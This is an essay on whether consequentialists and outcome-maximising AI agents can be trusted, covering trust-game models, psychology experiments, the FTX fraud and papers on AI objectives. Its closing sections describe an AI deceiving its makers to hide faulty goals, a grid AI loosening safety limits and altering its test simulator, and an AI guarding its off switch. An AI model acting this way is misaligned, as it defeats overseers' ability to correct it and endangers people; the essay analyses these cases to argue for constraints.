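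One reply to the essay is that these rules must refer to what the agent believes. Hardly anyone would object to supporting a company that used AI to help puppies; the objection is to supporting companies that may cause human extinction. On this view, a supporter breaks the rule only if they believe the company is likely to do great harm. Critics who think the danger is high should argue about the danger rather than accuse supporters of breaking a rule that depends on the critics' own beliefs.

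This is fair to people who make honest mistakes, but it makes the rule depend on the estimate again. If the limit is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, someone who believes the chance is 8 per cent may join the company, but someone who believes it is 12 per cent may not. This gives an ambitious applicant a reason to settle on the lower estimate. Another commenter argued that a rule is useful because it overrides such conclusions, and should therefore bind people with many different beliefs, including those who think it gives the wrong answer.

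A rule against lying meets this demand better than a rule against supporting dangerous companies. Officials normally know whether they believe what they are telling the public, without having to estimate the chance of a disaster. Some half-truths and omissions are hard to classify, but whether a statement is a lie does not depend on the forecast death toll.

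## Trusting a person who maximises the total good

An official who follows a strict rule against lying can usually tell when a statement would break it. It is harder for the people who depend on the official to predict whether the official will still follow the rule when breaking it seems to do more good. This is especially hard with an aggregate maximiser, someone who chooses whatever they estimate will produce the greatest total good.

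### A trust game

Suppose Ann is deciding whether to lend Ben some money. She gains 10 if he keeps his promise to repay her and loses 40 if he doesn't. If q is the chance that he breaks the promise, the expected value of lending is

10(1 − q) − 40q = 10 − 50q

Ann should therefore lend only if q is below 20 per cent.

Ben is a maximiser who cares about everyone equally, including Ann. Even if he never makes a mistake, he will break his promise whenever doing so brings other people more than 50 units of good, which is the difference between Ann's gain if he keeps it and her loss if he breaks it. Ann may admire his aims and still not want to bear that loss. A selfish borrower would be worse, because he would give her 50 units no weight. But Ann can also lend to someone who repays debts as a matter of course, and Ben is a riskier choice than that person.

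Ben's mistakes add to the risk. Suppose that defaulting would give others 49 units of good but take 50 from Ann, a net loss of one unit. Ben estimates the net effect with a normally distributed error, and defaults if his estimate is above zero.

| Standard deviation of Ben's error | Chance that he defaults | Value of lending to Ann |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | +8.9 |
| 1 | 16% | +2.1 |
| 1.5 | 25% | −2.6 |
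| 2 | 31% | −5.4 |

Ann should lend if the standard deviation is below about 1.2. But Ben makes his estimate in private, and she can't see how good it is.

Ben's record of keeping 14 promises is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for other borrowers. Someone who broke one promise in five would have only about a 4 per cent chance of keeping 14 in a row, so such a record is normally good evidence that a borrower is reliable, provided that the next promise resembles the earlier ones. But a maximiser may have kept all 14 because doing so seemed to produce the most good each time. Ann can therefore infer little from Ben's record about what he will do when he believes that her money could help to prevent a catastrophe.

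In a conversation with Molly Crockett, published by Edge as *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that other people can't trust someone who takes a consequentialist position, because in some circumstances that person might decide to break the rule with them. If Ann won't lend to Ben for this reason, he loses whatever good he would have done with the loan, so a maximiser has reasons of his own to become more trustworthy.

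### Christiano's rule

In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way for a person who maximises the total good to be trusted. He chooses whichever act has the consequences he likes best, but when he imagines choosing an act, he pretends that the choice causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who makes it.

Suppose Ben uses Ann's loan for a charitable project that does 30 units of good. If he repays her, the total is 30 + 10 = 40. When the debt falls due, he could instead give the money to a hospital and do another 60 units of good. The total would then be 30 + 60 − 40 = 50, so by an ordinary calculation he should default. Under Christiano's rule, Ben has to imagine that Ann knew beforehand that he would default in these circumstances. In that case she would not have lent him the money, and the total would have been zero. He therefore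 compares 40 with zero and repays her.

Christiano decides as if he did not yet know whether the other person would trust him. A borrower who reasons this way would count this loss even after Ann has made the loan.

The rule permits some broken promises. If Ben would come across such a hospital only once in every 100 loans, Ann could know this and still lend, because her expected gain would be 9.5. Defaulting on that one occasion would raise the average total from 40 to 40.1, so the rule allows it. Christiano accepts such exceptions, and says he would probably lie if declining to answer a question would itself give away a secret.

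The rule has a more drastic effect on the official who is tempted to deceive the public about a disaster. If everybody knew that the official told such lies, few people would believe this one, so it would achieve little. The official no longer has to decide whether the lie would cut the risk by two in a million or half in a million. But the rule makes less difference to acts that don't depend on trust. For example, a bomb can destroy a building even if everyone knows what kind of person planted it.

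Christiano gives several reasons for pretending. People judge him by their experience of him and of people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he would do, and the signs of character they see in his speech and manner. His choices affect some of these directly and are correlated with others. He argues that if these influences together account for everything people believe about him, replacing them with one imaginary influence leads to roughly the same decisions. Some of this depends on updateless decision theory, which tells agents to follow the policy they would have chosen before learning the details of their situation. A reader who rejects that theory has fewer reasons to adopt the rule.

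He also argues that secrecy protects a cheat less than one might think. Suppose Alice has a 50 per cent chance of catching Bob when he cheats, and that he loses 20 if caught, so his expected loss is 10. If her chance were only 5 per cent, Christiano would expect her to react about ten times as strongly, because she needs a larger penalty to deter him, has fewer cases to judge him by, and people see cheating that would probably go unnoticed as better evidence of someone's character. Bob would then lose 200 if caught, and his expected loss would still be 10. But reactions can't grow forever. If Bob can lose at most 200, a one-in-1,000 chance of being caught gives him an expected loss of only 0.2.

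Another advantage is simplicity, since it is easier to behave with integrity all the time than to work out exactly when one can get away with less. Christiano prefers his rule to the promise-keeping rules many consequentialists adopt. The people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any, and an ally bound only by the literal content of their word is not much better than one with no scruples.

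Six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the essay but was less sure about the whole subject. He had become more sympathetic to moral norms that don't rest on consequences, and thought his attempts to justify them by their consequences had involved some motivated reasoning. He had also become more hesitant about retaliation. In the essay, he had said he was willing to harm people who had wronged him, even when this had no direct benefit, but he now mostly limited this to people who had agreed to such penalties in advance.

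One commenter objected that an ideal utilitarian doesn't need a concept of integrity, since a correct calculation already includes the effects of breaking one's word. Christiano replied with Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment about a man stranded in the desert. A driver is good at telling whether the man will pay on arrival, and will take him to town only if he will. Once the man is safe, paying does him no good, so a man who considers only future effects would not pay. The driver foresees this and leaves him behind. The commenter also complained that Christiano had not shown his rule to be better than other rules of thumb. That complaint is fair, because Christiano's reasons support integrity in general much more strongly than they support his exact formula.

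Hoffman's *Taking integrity literally* raises a more serious problem. If someone is hiding Anne Frank's family in the attic, their Nazi neighbours would be very disappointed to learn of it. Under Christiano's rule, that disappointment seems to count against hiding the family, and Hoffman thinks it should have almost no moral weight. Christiano had replied that the neighbours would learn from this only how the person would behave as a dissident. Hoffman answers that letting people believe even that was dangerous under the Nazis.

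Taken literally, the rule has a still worse result. If everybody knew that this person was the kind who hides Jews, the police would search the attic, and the rescue would fail just as the official's lie would. The rule must therefore distinguish people whose trust the agent should protect from those whose expectations the agent may frustrate. Hoffman suggests that the line may lie between the parts of a relationship where people are trying to share information and those where they are trying to conceal it, but calls this only an intuition.

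### Holding a constraint for its own sake

A different remedy is to stop treating the rule as a means to an end. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) presents a choice between two surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never kill a patient for organs, because he finds murder abhorrent and almost unthinkable. Bob would never do it either, because the risk of being discovered and damaging consequentialism's reputation is too great.

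Most people would probably choose Andrew. Bob might kill a patient because he badly misjudged the risk of discovery, or because he correctly saw that there was none. The essay concludes that Bob should, if he can, become someone who values not murdering for its own sake. He could remain a consequentialist about everything else.

The same worry applies to someone who follows Christiano's rule only for its results, because they may later find an argument for dropping it. The essay suggests that a consequentialist could instead come to value integrity for its own sake and let most of the other constraints follow from it.

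Bob may not get a loan by pretending to be like Andrew because, the essay argues, people can see into one another's motives to some extent, and even weak evidence can be enough for a lender to refuse. Suppose that half of Ann's possible borrowers hold a real constraint and default 1 per cent of the time, while the other half default 30 per cent of the time. If she can't tell them apart, the average risk is 15.5 per cent and she lends to everyone. If she can do so with 70 per cent accuracy, the risk is about 10 per cent for those who seem sincere and 21 per cent for those who don't. She then refuses to lend to the second group, so a maximiser who seems insincere gets no loan, even though Ann's judgement is wrong three times in ten.

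One commenter thought the essay had neglected the hardest questions, which are how people can change themselves in this way and how they can prove that they have. The essay says the change must be more or less irrevocable, but suggests only that people embrace their common-sense moral intuitions. Another commenter compared this to Pascal's wager, where seeing the benefits of a belief doesn't make anyone believe it. Strong emotion might show that a person's constraint is sincere, since anger at a lie is harder to fake than calm disapproval. But a consequentialist may also be angry because the lie did harm.

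The change also rules out some acts that would have done good. A surgeon who finds murder unthinkable gives up very little, since killing patients for organs would almost never do good. But an official who finds every lie unthinkable may one day let people die when a lie would have saved them. How much a maximiser should give up therefore depends on how often breaking the constraint would do good and how much trust the constraint brings.

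### Whom people trust in experiments

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested whether people prefer partners like Andrew. American participants recruited online read what another person had said about a moral dilemma. In the footbridge case, one person thought it right to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers, and another thought killing was simply wrong. Participants then decided how much of 30 cents to send to that person. The researchers increased the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of it or keep it all.

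In the first study, 195 people rated the person who refused to push as more trustworthy, with an effect size d of 1.07. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effects on money were smaller and depended on the dilemma. In the trapdoor version, a switch drops the man onto the track. In the switch version, the trolley goes onto another track, where it kills one worker. In the soldier case, a wounded man who faces torture by the enemy begs his commander not to leave him behind.

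| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to the person who rejected the killing | Sent to the person who accepted it | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17, not significant |
| Soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

Whether people prefer someone who counts lives seems to depend on the case. In a larger study of 740 people, 70 per cent preferred the person who refused to kill in the footbridge case, but 64 per cent preferred the one who accepted the killing in the switch case. Everett and colleagues think that people distrust anyone who is willing to use a person merely as a means. This would explain why participants sent more money to the person who would kill the soldier, since killing the soldier respects his wishes. They still rated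 the person who refused as more moral.

In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) studied the question using disputes over COVID-19 instead of trolley problems. They separated two parts of utilitarianism. Instrumental harm means accepting harm to some people for a greater good, and impartial beneficence means giving everyone's welfare equal weight. In late 2020, 23,929 people in 22 countries read about leaders who took sides in these disputes. Three disputes concerned instrumental harm, such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first. The other two concerned impartial beneficence, such as whether to send medicine abroad if it would do more good there.

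On a seven-point scale, leaders who accepted instrumental harm scored 3.35 for trust, compared with 4.95 for those who rejected it. Leaders who showed impartial beneficence by wanting to help people wherever they lived were trusted more than those who put their own citizens first, scoring 4.51 against 3.98. This pattern appeared in all 22 countries.

The researchers also asked people to vote for a leader who would control a charitable donation and could keep some of it. In the disputes about harm, 28 per cent voted for the utilitarian leader, compared with 60 per cent in those about impartiality. These figures fell to 21 and 50 per cent after the main statistical model adjusted for factors including people's own views on the policies, so impartial leaders no longer had an advantage. A second planned model found an effect in the same direction, but it did not reach the significance threshold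 the researchers had set in advance. They attributed this to how the model handled differences between countries and dilemmas, and seven further models supported the original result. Nearly half the participants failed the comprehension check for the vote, but including them made little difference.

These findings suggest that a leader can aim at everyone's good without losing trust, but that people object when the leader is willing to sacrifice some of them for it. But the leaders in the study were anonymous and imaginary, and people may want different things from a friend. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) had examined the same two parts of utilitarianism in four studies with 2,086 people. Other researchers have since described work in which people preferred a friend or spouse who put family first, but a political leader who was impartial.

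### Replications and a rival explanation

The basic footbridge result has held up. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the 2016 study, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and lists it as successful. But Bostyn and Roets later found that the result does not extend to every dilemma.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, analysed answers from 930 people who each played a series of trust games. The study's dilemma was about a gas leak in a military hospital, where saving a group of patients meant sending the gas towards a soldier. It had 32 versions, which varied details such as the number of patients and whether the gas was deadly.

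These details had little effect on trust, which depended mostly on whether the partner agreed with the participant. On a five-point scale, participants who favoured sacrificing the soldier trusted partners who agreed with them about 1.2 points more than partners who did not. Participants who opposed the sacrifice trusted partners who favoured it about 0.8 points less than partners who also opposed it. Most participants favoured the sacrifice, so overall they trusted utilitarian partners more. Whether the harm was a means of saving the patients or a side effect made no detectable difference in this experiment, which counts against the explanation that Everett, Pizarro and Crockett had given.

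Everett's group had considered and rejected this rival explanation in their 2016 study, because in the footbridge case even participants who favoured pushing the man generally showed no preference for partners who agreed with them. Bostyn and colleagues point out that this preference did appear in three later studies by Everett's group. Their own main study used only one basic dilemma and excluded 425 people because of a confusing comprehension question, although the full sample gave much the same results. Agreement and the type of harm probably both matter, with neither explaining all the results.

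More recent evidence supports the older finding. In the first experiment of *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025), two groups of participants began by investing about the same in a trust game, 5.94 and 5.79 tokens. The first group then saw someone make a utilitarian judgement and invested 3.73 tokens, while the second saw a non-utilitarian judgement and invested 6.89. This is a large difference, about one standard deviation.

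Predictability may be part of the explanation. PsyPost's *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* reports on six studies by Turpin and colleagues that linked moral impressions to how predictable a person seems. The participants were 1,988 Americans and 81 people from traditional communities in Papua. The link fits Ann's problem, since the less sure she is about Ben's reasoning, the harder it is to tell whether the risk is below 20 per cent.

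### Whether the distrust is warranted

All these experiments measure what people expect of a utilitarian. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, also measured what utilitarians did. Of the people who had to decide whether to send their 20 cents, 69 per cent trusted a partner who rejected the trapdoor killing and 58 per cent trusted one who accepted it. But the partners returned almost the same share of the money, 33 per cent for those who rejected the killing and 34 per cent for those who accepted it.

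A second study found the same gap for generosity. Participants guessed that people who rejected the killing would give away 30 per cent of a small sum and that the others would give 24 per cent. The true figures were 22 and 24 per cent.

The evidence for a gap in trust is weaker than it looks. Capraro and colleagues' *Correction* (2019) confirms the figures of 69 and 58 per cent, but the original paper reports a p-value of 0.004 for the difference. With about 84 people in each group, the p-value should be about 0.12. The other trapdoor study, by Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, did find a significant difference. The comparison of actual behaviour included only 72 people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Capraro and colleagues also cite a study in which people who rejected such killings did cooperate more in an imaginary group game, though they were no more trustworthy in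 an imaginary trust game.

The experiments show that the distrust exists in many settings, but not that it is warranted. They also can't show that it is unwarranted when the stakes are high, because a consistent maximiser had no special reason to cheat in games where keeping 60 cents couldn't save a life. Most participants who accept one killing in a story are also not maximisers. The case for distrusting a real maximiser at extreme stakes rests on arguments like the one about Ann and Ben, which no experiment has tested.

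### Abuse, self-effacement and secrecy

A related objection is that utilitarianism is too easy to abuse. Anyone who wants to do something terrible can say that it serves the greater good, and a well-meaning person may miscalculate and believe the same. Chappell (2023), in *The Abusability Objection*, replies that such people are misusing the theory, since most past claims that terrible means would serve good ends have proved disastrously false. Utilitarianism recommends whichever way of deciding has the best expected results, so it can't recommend one that predictably does worse than an alternative.

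Chappell accepts that this leaves a problem, because people may apply the theory badly or invoke it insincerely. He suggests punishing anyone who violates human rights, without exception. Suppose someone claims that only torture will reveal where a nuclear bomb is hidden. If millions of lives really are at stake, the torturer should be willing to go to prison for it. This is a useful test of sincerity, but it wouldn't stop a sincere person with a fragile estimate, who would think that saving millions of lives was worth going to prison for.

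Utilitarianism may also be self-effacing, meaning that utilitarians should, by their own standard, believe some other theory because that would have better results. Derek Parfit took this possibility seriously in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), according to a commenter on a later essay by Holden Karnofsky. People who keep their promises for utilitarian reasons still believe in utilitarianism, and it may start to influence their decisions again. To prevent this, they might have to forget that they ever believed it. But if everybody forgot, nobody would notice when the accepted rules stopped working, so perhaps a few people should remain utilitarians.

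In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick thought that, on utilitarian principles, it may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because it suggests an elite that follows one morality and teaches its subjects another. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended secrecy of this kind in 2010.

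Chappell argues that self-effacement has no bearing on whether a theory is true. If a demon threatened to torture everyone forever unless people accepted false moral views, any sensible theory would imply that they should accept them. He also argues that the abusability objection may itself encourage abuse, because if critics keep telling people that utilitarianism justifies atrocities, some utilitarians may believe them.

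These are good replies to the claim that utilitarianism is false, but they help Ann less, because she needs to know whether she can believe Ben. If she knows that he thinks it can be right to deceive people about his own morality, his assurance that he always repays his debts gives her little reason to trust him, since he would say the same thing if he planned to default. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay said that utilitarians can win trust either by having real integrity, which on this view means not being wholly utilitarian, or by deceiving people extremely convincingly. Another replied that a complete consequentialist can have real integrity, because good consequentialist thinking doesn't mean doing whatever a naive estimate favours. This may be true, but Ann still has to work out whether Ben is that kind of consequentialist.

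### Karnofsky on maximising

The essay that drew these comments is about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, argues that anyone who maximises something is prepared to give up everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing. Nobody in the movement can define or measure "the good". Some members think it is better for more people to live in the distant future, and others think nearly the opposite.

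To see the danger, suppose someone divides ten units of effort between two goods, and x units spent on a good produce √x units of value. They think the second good is worthless, but they may be wrong.

| Effort on each good | Value if only the first matters | Value if both matter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 8 and 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

Putting everything into the first good loses 29 per cent of the possible value if both goods matter. Spending two units on the second good loses about 11 per cent if that good turns out to be worthless, and about 5 per cent if both matter. However, someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely and maximised expected value would also spend some effort on both. The example is an argument against maximising according to one's best guess, and it depends on diminishing returns.

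Karnofsky expects the reply that people should just maximise correctly. He agrees that honesty probably serves most plausible versions of the good, but doubts that anyone can make a case for this so compelling that nearly all utilitarians accept it. If 80 per cent of them decided that utilitarianism supports honesty and 20 per cent decided that it doesn't, he thinks their community would be unusually dishonest. The trust game supports this. If one member in five always betrayed her trust and Ann couldn't tell which, she would gain nothing on average by lending to a randomly chosen member, so the honest 80 per cent would lose her trust too.

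He also points out that promoting a goal can make it harder to achieve. For example, someone can consistently think that dishonesty makes the world worse and that telling everyone to maximise the good would lead to more dishonesty. He thinks effective altruists behave well mostly because they are reasonable people with mixed values, and that they should keep tempering the movement's ideas with moderation.

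Several commenters disagreed. One thought that the strongest pressures on the movement already favour moderation, since its members want to be liked and to live normal lives, and that uncertainty about the good may keep maximisers safe by making them hedge. Another proposed that people should switch to expected value calculations once these become good enough, and someone else asked how anyone would know when that had happened. A third replied, much as Bales did, that consequentialists can choose some other way of deciding if it works better. Karnofsky can agree with this, because his worry is about people who have accepted the goal but not the argument for pursuing it indirectly.

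### FTX

About two months after Karnofsky's essay appeared, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried was among the best-known supporters of effective altruism and had said he planned to give away most of his fortune. FTX had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing.

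A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court heard arguments in his appeal in November 2025. Under a bankruptcy plan that a court approved in 2024, most customers were to get back at least the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the collapse, although many of the cryptocurrencies they had held were by then worth much more. The repayment does not show that the risk was acceptable, since the customers had not agreed to take it.

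The strongest evidence of a consequentialist motive comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud. She testified that Bankman-Fried did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into utilitarianism, and that the only rule that mattered to him was to do whatever would maximise utility. Her account is consistent with what he had told Tyler Cowen about playing double or nothing with the world. But Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors and had reason to hope for a lighter sentence.

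Other evidence points towards more ordinary motives. Shortly after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried by message whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, and he more or less agreed. FTX also spent money on expensive property in the Bahamas and on celebrity endorsements. This is much how someone who wanted wealth and status would have spent it, though a maximiser might call it an investment in the company. People often commit fraud to cover losses and avoid exposure, without any theory of ethics. He may well have had several motives, including a sincere belief in his cause that made it easier to excuse what he was doing.

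Even if his motives were wholly consequentialist, the case does not fit every part of the argument about fragile calculations. FTX's customers faced a familiar risk, a run on an exchange that has lent out its deposits, rather than a one-in-a-million chance that nobody could measure. A prudent utilitarian would have rejected the scheme without any difficult arithmetic. Christiano's rule also clearly forbids it, because customers would have kept their money elsewhere if they had known that the person running FTX would lend their deposits to his own trading firm.

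One case is also weak evidence of how often maximisers betray people who trust them. Suppose 1 per cent of people who run financial firms commit a major fraud, and ten sincere maximisers run such firms. The chance that at least one of the ten commits a major fraud is about 10 per cent if maximisers are like everyone else, and about 65 per cent if their rate is 10 per cent. A single case would then favour the higher rate by nearly seven to one, but only if somebody chose the ten people before knowing what they would do, and if Bankman-Fried was a sincere maximiser. Critics chose his case because it was spectacular, and nobody has counted the maximisers who did not betray their customers.

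## Artificial agents with objectives defined by outcomes

People who break promises for the greater good may also be greedy, or afraid that someone will discover their losses. A machine need not have either motive. In a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argued that the rule against letting ends justify means is meant for humans. He thought their evolved tendency to be corrupted by power would not arise by itself in a well-designed AI.

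Yudkowsky therefore would not endorse the rule for a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates. Suppose such an AI could save five people only by pushing one in front of a train, and judged this right even after allowing for how people would react to hearing about it. He would not take that judgment as a sign that something had gone wrong with the AI.

But an AI with no self-serving bias can still reach fragile verdicts, because there is no record of unprecedented disasters against which to check its estimates. His argument also assumes that the AI doesn't acquire this bias some other way, but today's models learn from human writing and may learn how people make excuses as well as how they reason. In *Claude's Constitution*, the AI company Anthropic says it expects its Claude models to draw on human concepts by default because they learn from such writing.

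The unilateralist's curse depends on agents making independent errors, but copies of one model will tend to make the same errors. A single over-optimistic copy is therefore less of a danger, but a second opinion from another copy adds little, and every copy that meets the same situation may reach the same mistaken conclusion.

### An AI that decides to deceive its makers

Yudkowsky did propose one injunction for machines in *Ethical Injunctions*, also on Read the Sequences: an AI that concludes it should fool its programmers should shut itself down instead. He imagines an AI whose makers, while still working on its goals, mistakenly cause it to want to fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If it is clever enough, it will realise that its makers would correct this and that it should hide the change from them.

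Suppose that 1 per cent of AIs at this stage have faulty goals, and that half of those decide to deceive their makers. Suppose also that deception is right for one sound AI in 10,000, and that only those sound AIs choose it. Among a million AIs, 5,000 faulty ones and 99 sound ones would decide to deceive, so about 98 per cent of the deceivers would be faulty.

A maximiser that knew these odds might still go ahead, since a 2 per cent chance of being right is enough if the promised benefit is large. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the shutdown to be automatic. An AI with faulty goals would probably decide against shutting down if it could reconsider. But before anything goes wrong, the same AI has reason to keep the rule, because it can see that a later decision to deceive would probably be a malfunction. The rule also rules out deception in the 99 cases in which it would have been right.

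In 2008 Yudkowsky said that he had not worked out the mathematics of this idea, and that adding such a rule as an ad hoc patch would not work. His two essays are consistent, because one concerns an AI with good goals and the other an AI that may have bad ones. But people who see an AI they built choose to sacrifice someone may not know whether its goals are good.

### How much a safe objective has to contain

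In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would have to supply to specify an agent's goals correctly. They call an objective consequentialist if it rewards an agent only for outcomes, regardless of how the agent achieves them. Rewarding an AI for curing cancer fits this definition, but training it to copy doctors doesn't, because that judges the actions themselves.

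In their model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a score between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy reward, perhaps built from code, human ratings or a written constitution. The agent picks the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward. It knows exactly how likely each outcome is under each policy, so any danger comes from the difference between the proxy and the designer's true preferences.

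Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. Contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy that uses no information about the world or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot running a random neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Primordial value is the best expected true reward when a capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's. This agent may rearrange the whole world for an arbitrary purpose. Marklund and colleagues assume that primordial value is close to zero and far below contemporary value. They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

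One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on how few outages occur and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase both the proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent AI could not have done this, because nobody would have accepted its changes to the code.

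The main theorem gives a minimum for I, the number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. Let T be the catastrophe threshold, and let b be primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that baseline. Let a be attainability, the chance that a capable agent aiming for one particular outcome could bring it about. This is an average over the environments the agent might face, taken for the most attainable outcome. Then

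D = T log₂(T / b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T) / (1 − b))

I ≥ D / a

If T is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is 4.48 − 0.50, or about 3.98 bits. If attainability is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 3.98 million bits.

D grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome. The bound divides D by attainability because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. The designer is safe only if the top-ranked outcome is acceptable in most of the groups, and the proxy needs separate information for each group.

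Four million bits is only half a megabyte. A reward model with seven billion 16-bit parameters can hold 112 billion bits, so the bound would rule it out only if attainability were below about one in 28 billion. At an attainability of one in a trillion, the bound is half a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. They offer illustrations rather than measurements, suggesting that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

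### What the theorem assumes

The theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, someone who learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about a slightly different blackout, whereas people and reward models routinely generalise between similar cases. A second theorem allows for some generalisation by sorting outcomes into groups, with every outcome in a group having the same reward. Attainability then refers to reaching any outcome in a group.

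How much this helps depends on the size of the groups. If they were as broad as "nearly everyone is dead" and "life goes on much as before", a capable agent could probably reach either, and the bound would fall to about four bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all, so a group would be no easier to reach than one outcome in it. Their argument is plausible for narrow groups but not for such broad ones.

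The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of what is attainable, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. It does not cover designers who keep correcting the objective, an approach Marklund and colleagues consider a promising way to reduce the risk. They also note that many AI systems stop learning before release and then do not explicitly maximise any objective, although some people worry that they may behave as if they did.

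The theorem gives only the minimum information a proxy must contain, so a proxy that meets this minimum may still be unsafe. The theorem also does not show that rule-based objectives are safe. Marklund and colleagues contrast these with consequentialist objectives but prove nothing about them, and a rule against causing blackouts might need just as much detail to close its loopholes.

### Why limited optimisation can help

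Marklund and colleagues regard their result as a formal version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem resembles the optimizer's curse, since the agent seeks out outcomes that score too high on the proxy. But here the error is in what the agent values, so understanding the world better only helps it find those outcomes.

They also prove that a flawed proxy can be useful if the agent does not optimise it too hard. Suppose an agent has 1,000 policies that look equally good beforehand. In truth, 900 are worth 0.5 and 99 are worth 0.8, and the proxy scores them correctly. The last policy is worth nothing, but it exploits a flaw in the proxy and scores 1. The agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimisation pressure.

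| Pressure (λ) | Chance of choosing the exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 35% | 0.52 |
| 40 | 97% | 0.03 |

Moderate pressure makes the agent choose good policies more often without often choosing the exploit. At a pressure of 20, the agent does slightly worse than it would by choosing at random, and an unlimited maximiser always picks the exploit. The designer cannot find the best pressure by watching the proxy score, because that score keeps rising with pressure.

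According to the theorem, optimising some proxy at some level of pressure will beat contemporary value, however little information the designer can supply. The only condition is that some of the policies that look equally good beforehand may in fact be better than others. The theorem does not identify the right level of pressure. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping its training early, but both methods also limit how much good the model can do.

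### The case for absolute constraints

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes a different limit, which is to train AI systems never to perform certain acts, however much value those acts would produce. One of its arguments, close to Yudkowsky's, is that an AI that wants to kill millions of people may have correctly worked out that this is for the best, but is far more likely to have the wrong goals.

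Another argument for rules applies even if the AI has calculated correctly. Suppose the resources needed to make 100 humans happy could instead support a million artificial beings, each ten times happier. Replacing the humans would produce 100,000 times as much happiness, so an AI that maximised wellbeing would do it. Its designers could try to make it believe that humans are worth more than these beings, but a capable learner might discover that this was false, or draw dangerous conclusions from it. An AI constrained not to replace humans could accept that doing so would produce more happiness and still refuse.

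Barrington also thinks constraints would make AI systems easier to switch off. An agent that maximises value has a reason to protect its off switch unless its designers make it exactly indifferent to whether anyone presses it, which is very hard. An agent with a duty not to interfere can prefer to stay on and still let people turn it off. Constraints would also protect systems that learn by trying new things, because some mistakes are too harmful to make even once.

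An AI with absolute constraints still needs a limit on how much risk it may take. Barrington proposes multiplying the seriousness of a violation by its probability and then rounding the result. If one killing counts as 1 and the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1, it treats a 4 per cent risk of killing one person as zero and may weigh it against other benefits. A one-in-a-million risk of killing a billion people counts as 1,000, so the AI cannot ignore it. The method therefore distinguishes a small risk to one person from the same risk to a billion. But with these numbers, any chance above five in 100 billion of killing a billion people also counts as a violation, and no AI could estimate such chances reliably.

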